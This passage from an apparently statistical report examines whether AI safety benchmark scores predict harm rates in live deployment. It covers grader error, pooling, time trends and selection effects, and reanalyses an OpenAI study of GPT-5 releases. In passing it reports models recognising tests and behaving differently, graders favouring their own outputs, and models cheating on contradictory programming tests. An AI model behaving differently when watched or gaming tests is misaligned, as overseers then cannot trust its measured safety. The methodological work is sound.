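Missing tasks can have a similar effect. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. Faulty tasks are harder to notice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Repeated runs do not correct this error, because every run includes the same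 broken tasks.

For safety benchmarks, the grader can matter more than any of these. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models graded 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The replies came from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7%. In this study and one on labelling political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for such differences.

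Those percentages describe how much a score could move if the developer changed the grader. If the developer always uses the same grader, its general strictness affects every score and largely cancels when releases are compared. Any difference in how strictly it grades different releases remains in the comparison, but Messing's analysis does not estimate that difference.

### Small counts and changing traffic in harm rates

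If the harm rate is 5 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 graded replies will contain about 35 harmful ones. The standard error of a rare count is roughly its square root, in this case 5.9, so the relative error is 17%. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but list only about 200,000 for each of the three earlier deployments. A sample of 200,000 would contain about ten harmful replies, with a relative error of 32%.

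These errors are about as large as those in the benchmark. A 5% failure rate on 400 prompts means 20 failures and a relative error of 22%. To get the same relative precision at a harm rate of 5 per 100,000, a developer would have to grade about 400,000 live replies.

The square-root rule assumes that harmful replies occur independently. If the 35 replies came from 12 users with about three each, the relative error would be nearer 29%. Such clustering is unlikely when a developer randomly samples a small fraction of very heavy traffic, because two sampled replies will rarely come from the same user. It is more likely in a small service that grades every conversation.

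Changes in traffic are another source of error, and they altered GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour by a factor of about 2.5 in the worst category. Williams and colleagues' samples cover very different periods, from two weeks in March 2026 for GPT-5.4 to more than three months in 2025 for GPT-5. Grading more conversations from the same two weeks would reduce sampling error but would not make those weeks more typical.

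Developers may also change the system prompt or the safeguards while a release is in use. If a developer adds a filter halfway through the measurement period that blocks half of all harmful replies, the average harm rate falls by a quarter although the model is the same. This is a real reduction in harm to users, but it is an error in an estimate of how the new model changed harm. A benchmark run on the model alone before release would not contain the same error, so such changes usually weaken the observed correlation.

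### One grader for both measures

A benchmark with its own prompts shares no sampling error with a harm rate measured on live traffic. If, in addition, unit tests score the benchmark and people who have not seen its results count the harm, the two measurements are unlikely to share any error. Using one language model to grade both the benchmark replies and the live replies gives them a common source of error.

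Not all of a grader's mistakes are shared. If it misreads individual replies at random, its mistakes on the benchmark are unrelated to its mistakes on live conversations, and they only add noise. Systematic mistakes can affect both measures. Schultzberg analyses these using the grader's sensitivity and specificity. For a benchmark that counts correct answers, sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true share of correct answers is *p*, then:

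observed share = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

If the grader is equally accurate on the old and new models, subtracting one observed share from the other gives:

observed change = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × true change

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, every change shrinks by 15%. If this is true of every release, the correlation with harm stays the same, because multiplying all the changes by the same positive number does not affect it.

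If the grader's accuracy differs between the models, the formula has two more terms. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one:

observed change = (*Se*₀ + *Sp*₀ − 1) × true change + (*Se*₁ − *Se*₀) × *p*₁ − (*Sp*₁ − *Sp*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)

In Schultzberg's example, the new model's true share of correct answers is 65%, a gain of 2 points. The table shows what the developer would observe.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
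|---|---|---|---|
| True share of correct answers | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 |
| Observed, grader equally accurate on both | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 |
| Observed, sensitivity 0.87 on the new model | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |

A three-point difference in sensitivity between the models makes a real gain look like a loss. Using more prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. If the developer knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between the models, an observed change of −0.25 is consistent with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2.

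The same algebra applies to harm, where sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags. False alarms are a particular problem because harm is rare in live traffic. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, false alarms will outnumber real cases by two to one. If the grader wrongly flags 1.5 in 10,000 harmless replies from the next release, perhaps because its replies are in a different style, the measured harm rate rises by 5 per 100,000 with no change in actual harm. The same increase in false alarms would add only about 0.005 percentage points to a benchmark failure rate of 5%. This error therefore mostly affects the harm rate, unless the benchmark's difficult prompts produce many more false alarms than ordinary ones.

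Harmful replies that the grader misses lower both measures in proportion. If the grader flags 20% fewer of one release's harmful replies, that release's benchmark failure rate and harm rate will both be about 20% too low. Because this bias varies by release, it makes the errors in the two measures positively correlated. The next table shows the size of that correlation for a 5% failure rate and a harm rate of 5 per 100,000, if the only errors were sampling error and differences in the grader's sensitivity. The left column gives the standard deviation of sensitivity across releases, as a percentage of its average.

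| Variation in sensitivity | Error correlation: 400 prompts, 700,000 live replies | Error correlation: ten times as many of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.91 |

With small samples, a slight inconsistency in the grader hardly matters, because sampling error is much larger. Larger samples reduce sampling error but not the grader's error, so the errors that remain are more strongly correlated. They still inflate the observed correlation only if the correlation between errors exceeds the true correlation by enough.

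### Evidence that graders treat models differently

A model used as a grader could be more accurate for some models than for others because it favours its own writing. Schultzberg cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, as evidence of this. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the whole GPT-5 series. If that grader is lenient towards replies that resemble its own, GPT-5 would look safer than it was, and later releases would benefit less as their style moved away from GPT-5's.

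Larsen's data contain a more recent hint of self-preference. Two graders labelled the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model made by Meta. A larger Llama model classed 83.1% of them as refusals, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku classed 79.3% as refusals. The Llama grader's greater leniency could reflect self-preference, or it could be lenient towards every model. Across the two models whose replies both graders labelled, they agreed on 89.1% of replies. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

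Graders can also respond to features irrelevant to what they should measure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that signs of prestige shifted a model's ratings of business texts by 12 to 13 points. It concludes that such errors can weaken, exaggerate or reverse a relationship. A new model's more polished style could plausibly have a similar effect on a safety grader.

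None of this shows how much a grader's accuracy varies across successive releases from one developer. Those releases are more alike than models from different companies, so the variation may be small. A developer could measure the variation by having people label a sample of replies from each release, with enough harmful replies to estimate the grader's sensitivity and enough harmless ones to estimate its specificity.

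### Prompts and conversations used twice

Many benchmarks take their prompts from real traffic. If the developer draws the prompts once and reuses them for every release, any peculiarity of the set biases every score by roughly the same amount, and most of that bias cancels when releases are compared. The bias is also unrelated to the sampling error in later harm rates, which come from new conversations.

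If the developer refreshes a benchmark for every release, its score and the harm rate can share a bias that varies by release. Suppose a news story doubles the number of questions about weapons for two weeks. If the developer takes both the benchmark prompts and the harm rate from those weeks, the benchmark score and the harm rate will both rise even if the model is no worse. If the two samples come from the same small set of conversations, they also share random error, because an unusually harmful set raises both figures.

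Choosing prompts because a model failed on them also biases the benchmark against that model. Suppose every release fails half the time on each of a set of prompts, and the developer builds the benchmark from the ones release A happened to fail. If the developer counts A's original replies, A fails every prompt and release B fails only about half, so B looks safer when it is not. If the developer also measures A's harm rate on the conversations those prompts came from, the same chance failures raise that rate too. The developer can remove both errors by having A answer the prompts again and measuring its harm rate on other conversations.

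Two estimates of change can also share an error if both subtract the same noisy rate. A developer might predict the change in harm by replaying old conversations with the new release and subtracting the old release's live rate from the result. Later, the developer measures the actual change by subtracting that same live rate from the new release's live rate. If the old live rate is too high by chance, both changes will be too low. If the three rates are independent and equally precise, the errors in the two changes have a correlation of 0.5. Williams and colleagues avoided this when predicting whether harm would rise or fall by comparing simulated rates for both releases.

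Two measures share random error when they are scored on the same conversations. For example, a developer might use an automatic monitor's flags as the surrogate and human reviewers' flags as the measure of harm. If the monitor and the reviewers each flag 40 replies in a sample, and 30 of those replies are the same, the sampling errors in the two rates have a correlation of about 30/40, or 0.75. As in the placebo experiments, a larger sample would not reduce that correlation. Scoring each measure on a different random half of the conversations would remove it, but errors from a shared grader or an unusual period of traffic would remain because they affect both halves.

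### Changes to the grader between releases

A developer may replace the grader or rewrite its instructions partway through a series of releases. If the developer doesn't rescore the earlier releases, the change creates a bias that varies by release and affects both the benchmark score and the harm rate.

Suppose six releases all have a true benchmark failure rate of 5% and a true harm rate of 5 per 100,000. The same grader is used for both measures. It finds 75% of harmful replies from the first three releases, and an improved version finds 90% from the last three. Ignoring false alarms and sampling error, the measured rates are 3.75% and 3.75 per 100,000 for the early releases, and 4.5% and 4.5 per 100,000 for the later ones. The measured rates are perfectly correlated even though neither true rate changed. Changes between consecutive releases are also perfectly correlated, but only because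 both measures rise once, when the grader improves. The other four changes are zero on both measures.

Regrading every release with the new version would turn this into a constant bias. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's benchmark results because OpenAI had changed its graders since first publishing them. A developer can correct the harm rates in the same way only if it has kept the old live conversations.

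## What besides noise can make a benchmark look predictive across releases?

Even with exact measurements, a benchmark can correlate strongly with harm across past releases and still be useless for judging the next one. This can happen when an analyst combines groups of releases with different average scores and harm, when scores and harm follow the same trend over time, or when a few releases line up by chance. Releasing only the models that pass a test usually lowers the correlation, but it can also make the correlation look perfect after a correction for noise.

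### Pooling groups that differ

Schultzberg shows that pooling, or computing one correlation across several groups, can produce a strong correlation between measures that are unrelated within each group. Suppose a developer makes minor and major changes to its models equally often. Within each kind, the effects on the benchmark and on harm are unrelated, and both have a variance of 1. Major changes average 3 units above the overall mean on both measures, and minor changes average 3 units below it. The pooled correlation is then 0.9.

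The pooled variance of each measure is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, or 1 + 3² = 10. The covariance within the groups is zero, so the pooled covariance of 3 × 3 = 9 comes entirely from the gap between them. The pooled R-squared is therefore 9²/(10 × 10), or 0.81. The benchmark separates major changes from minor ones, which the developer could already do, but it predicts nothing among major changes alone. If the groups were 1 unit either side of the mean instead of 3, the pooled R-squared would be 0.25.

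In a simulation with more realistic groups, Schultzberg assigned an R-squared of 0.72 to revisions of a model's instructions and 0.02 to replacements of the model. The pooled data had an R-squared of 0.27, which is accurate for neither group. A release rule fitted to the pooled data was meant to ensure that fewer than 5% of the changes released without an A/B test were useless or harmful. When applied to model replacements, it released 9.8% of them without a test, and 10.6% of those failed to improve the outcome. A rule fitted only to replacements would have sent all of them to an A/B test.

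Pooling harm categories can reverse a relationship. In this invented example, each release does better on the benchmark and causes more harm than the one before it.

| Release | Sexual content: benchmark failures (%) | Sexual content: harm per 100,000 | Self-harm: benchmark failures (%) | Self-harm: harm per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 90 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 110 | 1 | 6 |

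Within each category the correlation is −1. Across all six pairs it is 0.95, because sexual content has higher rates than self-harm on both measures. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual harm rates, but it also pools categories, 20 across three deployments.

An analyst can check whether differences between groups explain a correlation by subtracting each group's average and recomputing it. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards, so greater ability in a language seemed to go with better safety. Subtracting the average for each model and each language left a correlation of −0.03.

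Pooling can also hide a relationship. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) simulates five classes of medical treatment in which the surrogate works well within each class but poorly overall. Suppose two groups of releases each have an R-squared of 0.64 and the same average benchmark score, but their average harm rates are four standard deviations apart. Pooling them lowers the R-squared to 0.13, because the benchmark cannot account for the gap between the groups.

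Schultzberg advises developers to define the groups before estimating anything, then test whether the line relating benchmark to outcome has the same slope in each. With only a few releases per group, this test would detect only the largest differences in slope.

### Trends over time

Newer releases are usually more capable, and developers revise their safety training between releases. If a benchmark failure rate and a harm rate both fall over the same years, they will be correlated whether or not one is informative about the other.

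Suppose both rates fall steadily and also vary at random around their trends, with no connection between the two sets of random variations. Each release lowers both rates by half the standard deviation of that random variation. The approximate correlation between the two rates depends on the length of the series:

| Releases | Correlation between levels | Correlation between changes |
|---|---|---|
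| 5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0 |

Adding more releases makes the problem worse, because the trend then accounts for more of the total variation. Release date would predict harm at least as well as this benchmark.

Capability tends to rise with release date. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two across 757 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a linear time trend to each of five capability benchmarks, and the trends accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. One underlying dimension explained 90% of the variation across the five benchmarks before removing these trends, and still explained 77% afterwards.

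Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern in 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard in July 2026. The twelve benchmarks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.79. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores, and adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. Models released at the same time therefore still differ in general capability, so adjusting only for date leaves some of the influence of general capability in the data.

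### Do safety scores follow general capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how much safety benchmarks measure general capability. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score, the weighted sum on which the models differed most, and compared it with safety scores across up to 26 chat models. Higher safety scores meant safer models.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
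|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test. A developer could raise either score by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

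Those models are now several generations old, but the problem persists. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 48 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others meant to measure the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative.

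One of their examples is BBQ, a social bias benchmark that can end up testing reasoning. In one question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A prejudiced model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

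The relationship between capability and sycophancy may also have changed direction. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), simulated users pressed 60 models over four turns to accept a falsehood, write something improper such as a false doctor's note, or endorse a bad plan. Models gave in less often if they were more capable (a rank correlation of −0.64) or more recent (−0.67). The test differs from the one in *Safetywashing*, so the change may come from the test rather than the models.

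Capability and release date had a correlation of 0.92 in Parikh's data, too high to separate their effects. With date held fixed, the correlation between capability and giving in shrank to −0.23. With capability held fixed, the correlation between date and giving in was −0.10. Neither figure was statistically significant. After subtracting each company's average, the correlation between capability and giving in was still −0.58, so pooling companies did not explain the original result.

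Other measures of safety rise only weakly with capability, or not at all. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general quality, as rated by users, and their safety in tests of whether they would misuse dangerous tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. That correlation was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 in an extended comparison of 40.

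All of these studies concern test results. A trend can inflate the correlation between a benchmark and harm only if the harm rate follows the trend too, and the four deployments that Williams and colleagues studied are too few to establish that it does.

A trend is not necessarily misleading. Zhu points out that the part of a score that changes with release date includes real progress. If better safety training has lowered both benchmark failures and harm, the benchmark has correctly measured the improvement. But a developer about to release a model needs to know whether that model departs from the trend, and the benchmark helps with this only if it predicts harm better than the release date and a general capability score already do.

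### What comparing changes costs

Comparing changes from one release to the next removes a steady trend, because the trend adds the same amount to every change and adding a constant does not affect a correlation. The last column of the table of trends therefore contains only zeros.

Changes between releases are measured less reliably than levels. Suppose ten releases improve by one unit each on average, the true values vary around this trend with a variance of 1, and estimation error also has a variance of 1. The true levels have a variance of about 10.2, mostly because of the trend, so their reliability is 10.2/11.2, or 0.91. A change between two releases contains two random departures from the trend and two errors, so its true variance and error variance are both 2 and its reliability is 0.5. If both measures behave this way and their errors are unrelated, a true R-squared of 0.64 between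 changes will appear as 0.16.

An analyst can instead subtract a fitted trend line from each series, as Krakauer and Zhu did for benchmark scores. This keeps all ten releases, but it works only if the trend has the same shape as the line. It can fail if each release keeps its predecessor's faults and adds a few changes. Two unrelated series that develop this way wander up and down, and can stay high or low together for long periods. The correlation between their levels has a standard deviation of about 0.5 however long the series are, compared with 0.14 for 50 independent releases. Subtracting a straight line removes only part of this wandering, but comparing changes between releases removes all of it because the changes are independent.

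Comparing changes instead of levels does not help if the trend is uneven. If major releases improve both measures a lot and minor releases improve both a little, the changes will be correlated for the same reason as in Schultzberg's construction, which already uses changes.

### Few releases and many benchmarks

With four independent releases, normally distributed measurements and no true relationship, the correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 one time in twenty. If a developer tries ten unrelated benchmarks, the chance that at least one correlation exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The highest of the ten correlations will be above 0.87 half the time.

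| Independent releases | Average R-squared | Chance that one benchmark's correlation is above 0.9 or below −0.9 | Chance that at least one of ten benchmarks exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 29% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Four releases give only three changes, so the first row, not the second, applies to a developer who compares changes. The changes overlap, but this raises the 29% only to about 30%. A developer with ten benchmarks and four releases would have to require a correlation of at least 0.99 to keep the chance of a false success below 5%. With ten releases, 0.76 would be enough.

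A correlation across a few models can arise by chance, as Wang and colleagues found in their own data. They compared AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, with R-Judge, which tests whether it can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm were worse at recognising harmless records as harmless. The correlation of −0.64 looked like a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but across 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated.

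Similar benchmarks provide fewer independent chances of a fluke than unrelated ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that three underlying abilities account for 77% of the variation among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. If ten benchmarks were equivalent to three independent ones, the chance that at least one correlates with harm above 0.9 by luck across four releases would fall from 40% to 14%. For the same reason, several similar benchmarks that all track harm provide little more evidence than one of them would.

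An analyst who scores one benchmark in several ways also has more chances of finding a fluke. On the same 18 models, Wang and colleagues correlated R-Judge results with avoidance of blackmail and leaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. The correlation was +0.41 when they scored R-Judge by the share of harmless records a model recognised, +0.19 when they averaged its accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, and −0.46 when they scored only the share of unsafe records it caught. An analyst who chose the scoring method after seeing these figures could present R-Judge as either useful or misleading.

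### Related releases

The calculations above treat every release as independent, but developers often build a new model with data and methods from the previous one. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 versions from six model families the same 60 programming tasks. In each task, one automatic test contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. Model family accounted for 31% of the variation in cheating between versions. Randomly sorting the versions into six groups of the same sizes would account for about 12% on average, so the families differ moderately.

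A model family's earlier versions also did not reliably predict how its next version would behave. The odds of cheating fell by 71% a year overall, partly through sharp drops between consecutive versions of the same family. In one family, however, cheating stayed common from the first version to the last.

When each release resembles the one before it in both benchmark score and harm, a series contains less evidence than its length suggests. If the correlation between one release and the next is 0.7 for both, a standard approximation for long series gives an effective sample size of (1 − 0.7²)/(1 + 0.7²), or 0.34, times the number of releases. Twenty such releases provide about as much evidence of a relationship between score and harm as seven independent ones.

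Analysts who combine several companies' models can account for similarities among models from the same company by resampling whole companies instead of single models. Wang and colleagues studied 19 models and, after adjusting for general knowledge, found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and scores on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules). If the models are treated as independent, a correlation this strong would almost never arise by chance (*p* = 0.0005). But when they resampled the eight organisations that made the models, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the relationship could be weak or nearly perfect.

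### Releasing only the models that pass

A model that fails its safety tests may never be released, in which case it has no deployment harm rate. The record then contains only models that did well on the benchmark, and their scores vary less than those of all the models the developer built.

Suppose the benchmark has an R-squared of 0.60 with harm across all candidate models, and the developer releases only the safer half by benchmark score. If scores are normally distributed, their variance among the released models is 36% of the variance among all candidates. The line relating the benchmark to harm and the scatter around it stay the same, so R-squared falls to 0.36 × 0.60/(0.40 + 0.36 × 0.60), or about 0.35. The benchmark would look weaker among released models than it is across all candidates because the developer had already used it to choose which models to release.

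Selection can also create a negative correlation. Suppose a benchmark and a second safety test are unrelated, and the second test measures harm perfectly. If the developer adds the two failure scores with equal weight and releases the half of its models with the lower totals, a released model with a poor benchmark score will usually have done well on the second test. Among released models, the benchmark failure score would have a correlation of about −0.47 with harm, so models that did better on the benchmark would seem more dangerous.

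Selection can push a noise-corrected R-squared to 1, which is surprising given these effects. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on both measures have a variance of 1, the errors have a variance of 0.5, and the true R-squared is 0.60. The developer records only changes whose measured benchmark effect is above average. The usual correction for noise subtracts the error variance from each observed variance.

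| | All changes | Recorded changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Observed variance, benchmark | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| After subtracting 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Observed variance, outcome | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| After subtracting 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Covariance | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Uncorrected R-squared | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Corrected R-squared | 0.60 | 2.36 |

The uncorrected R-squared falls, as expected. The corrected one is impossible, and the usual procedure replaces it with 1.

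The correction fails because selection alters the errors as well as the true effects. A change with a poor true effect is recorded only if its error was favourable, so true effects and errors become negatively correlated and partly cancel in the observed variance. The correction therefore estimates the true variance among the recorded changes at 0.05 when it is about 0.58, and dividing by such a small number makes a moderate relationship look perfect.

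### Training against the benchmark

A benchmark that predicted harm well in the past may stop doing so once developers try to raise their scores on it. Krakauer notes that laboratories optimise their models for known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that tests of human intelligence do not have.

Suppose a benchmark's failure rate is the sum of two unrelated parts. One is a general tendency to misbehave, which also causes harm in use, and the other is specific to the test, such as how the model handles the style of its prompts. If the general part has a variance of 4 across past releases and the specific part a variance of 1, the benchmark predicts harm with an R-squared of 0.80. The fitted line predicts that a failure rate 5 points lower will reduce harm by 4 units. If the developer achieves that 5-point drop by training on prompts written in the style of the test, only the specific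 part changes and harm stays the same. Schultzberg simulates a similar case, in which large gains on the benchmark stop bringing gains for users.

Some scoring rules make it easy to raise a model's score without improving its judgment. R-Judge's main score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer who trained a model only to raise this score could therefore overtake those five with a model that calls every record unsafe.

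The relationship can also weaken without any such training. Williams and colleagues warn that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. If a new release recognises the benchmark more often than its predecessor, its benchmark failure rate can fall while its behaviour with real users stays the same.

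## What do paired records of benchmark scores and deployment rates show?

To test a benchmark as a surrogate, an analyst needs benchmark scores and deployment rates for the same series of releases. Developers hold the deployment rates, and OpenAI published some of them in 2026, in the study by Williams and colleagues. In those data, changes in scores on a safety benchmark explain about a third of the variation in changes in the rate of misbehaviour in deployment. This figure is fragile, because it depends mostly on two of the nine harm categories and drops sharply when recalculated with the scores that OpenAI later published for the same models.

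### How OpenAI paired the two measures

The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers measured the deployment rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine were misconduct, such as inventing search results.

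Williams and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting those rates for a new release. The first was their own method, deployment simulation, which replays conversations from the previous release with the new release writing the replies. The forecast was the share of those replies that the grader flagged.

The second forecast came from OpenAI's benchmark of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI calls it Challenging Prompts and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. It covers nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. OpenAI was still reporting it for GPT-5.6. Because the benchmark's failure rates are far higher than live rates, the researchers converted one into the other by fitting a line for each category through the three earlier releases:

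log(harm rate) = *a* × log(benchmark failure rate) + *b*

They then put GPT-5.4's benchmark score into the equation. The third forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a real test, because the researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts in early March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, then first looked at the live results on 21 April. They therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, although users already had the model.

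### Did the benchmark and the harm rate move in the same direction?

The table gives both measures for the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers. Each cell runs from GPT-5 through GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

| Category | Benchmark failures (%) | Flagged live replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 2.0 → 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Harassment | 24.1 → 29.4 → 19.0 → 21.0 | 32.0 → 70.4 → 56.0 → 63.4 |
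| Hate | 11.7 → 15.9 → 2.1 → 5.7 | 11.4 → 38.0 → 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 → 16.3 → 7.7 → 0 | 31.0 → 23.6 → 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 → 7.2 → 4.7 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 5.5 → 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 5.4 → 6.6 → 3.9 → 6.7 | 69.4 → 53.0 → 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9 → 8.7 → 0.9 → 3.4 | 2.4 → 9.4 → 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violence | 9.1 → 14.5 → 9.1 → 16.9 | 7.7 → 11.3 → 11.4 → 13.7 |
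| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8 → 4.1 → 2.1 → 2.9 | 35.2 → 19.7 → 24.9 → 15.9 |

Nine categories and three changes of release give 27 changes in the harm rate. The benchmark moved in the same direction as the harm rate in 16 of them, and the simulation did in 20. Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 13 changes in which the harm rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The benchmark matched the direction of seven of these, and the simulation matched 12.

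That five-change gap comes entirely from two categories. One is extremism, where every release scored a perfect zero on the benchmark, so the benchmark predicted no change, which counts as a miss all three times. The simulation was right all three times, but its rates of about 1 or 2 per 100,000 come from only a handful of flagged replies, so it may have been right partly by luck. Without extremism, the simulation correctly predicted nine of the ten large changes and the benchmark seven.

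In the other category, violent wrongdoing (help with violent crime), the benchmark failure rate rose, fell and rose again, while the harm rate fell, rose and fell. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have been wrong at every release about whether harm in this category had risen or fallen.

Excluding the three extremism ties, the benchmark correctly predicted whether harm would rise or fall in 16 of 24 cases. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and the true chance is probably higher because the 24 changes are related. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the benchmark failure rate rose in all eight remaining categories, but harm rose in only four. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate fell in all eight, and harm fell in five. In both cases the benchmark moved the same way in every category, so it couldn't show which kinds of harm would get worse. It did better from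 GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, getting seven of eight directions right.

### How strongly did the changes go together?

A correlation uses more of the data than a comparison of directions because it also accounts for the size of each change. This report calculates the correlations in the rest of its discussion of the OpenAI study from the study's published tables, except where it attributes them to the researchers.

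Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so it makes sense to measure each change as the natural logarithm of a ratio. For harassment from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the benchmark change is ln(29.4/24.1), or 0.20, and the harm change is ln(70.4/32.0), or 0.79. Zero has no logarithm, which rules out extremism and the last change in non-violent wrongdoing and leaves 23 changes.

| Across 23 changes | Value |
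|---|---|
| Variance of benchmark changes | 1.036 |
| Variance of harm changes | 0.316 |
| Covariance | 0.338 |
| Correlation: 0.338/√(1.036 × 0.316) | 0.59 |
| R-squared | 0.35 |

The slope of the line is 0.338/1.036, or 0.33, so when the benchmark failure rate doubled, flagged live replies rose by about 25% on average.

The usual 95% interval for the correlation, 0.24 to 0.81, is too narrow because the formula assumes that the 23 changes are independent. They come from only three transitions between releases, and successive transitions share a release. The Buyse-Molenberghs framework treats each transition as a trial, so a strict analysis would have three data points per category. The R-squared of 0.35 applies to the looser question of how well the benchmark predicts a change in some category at some release.

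Part of the correlation reflects all categories moving together. Subtracting the average change at each release from both measures leaves a correlation of 0.51. Part of it also comes from a few large swings. The largest contribution is the change in sexual content involving minors from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and without it the correlation falls to 0.46. Excluding both that category and hate leaves 17 changes, with a correlation of 0.09 and an interval from −0.41 to 0.55. That figure probably understates the relationship, because the two excluded categories account for about three quarters of the variation in the benchmark and any correlation is hard to see in a narrow range. Still, the remaining six categories provide hardly any evidence that the benchmark tracked harm.

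The results for sexual content show how a trend fitted to only three releases can mislead. Across GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the logarithms of the benchmark and deployment violation rates had a correlation of −0.99, so releases with worse benchmark scores had less sexual content in live traffic. GPT-5.4 did worse on the benchmark, and the fitted line therefore predicted that live violations would fall to 54 per 100,000, but they rose to 110.

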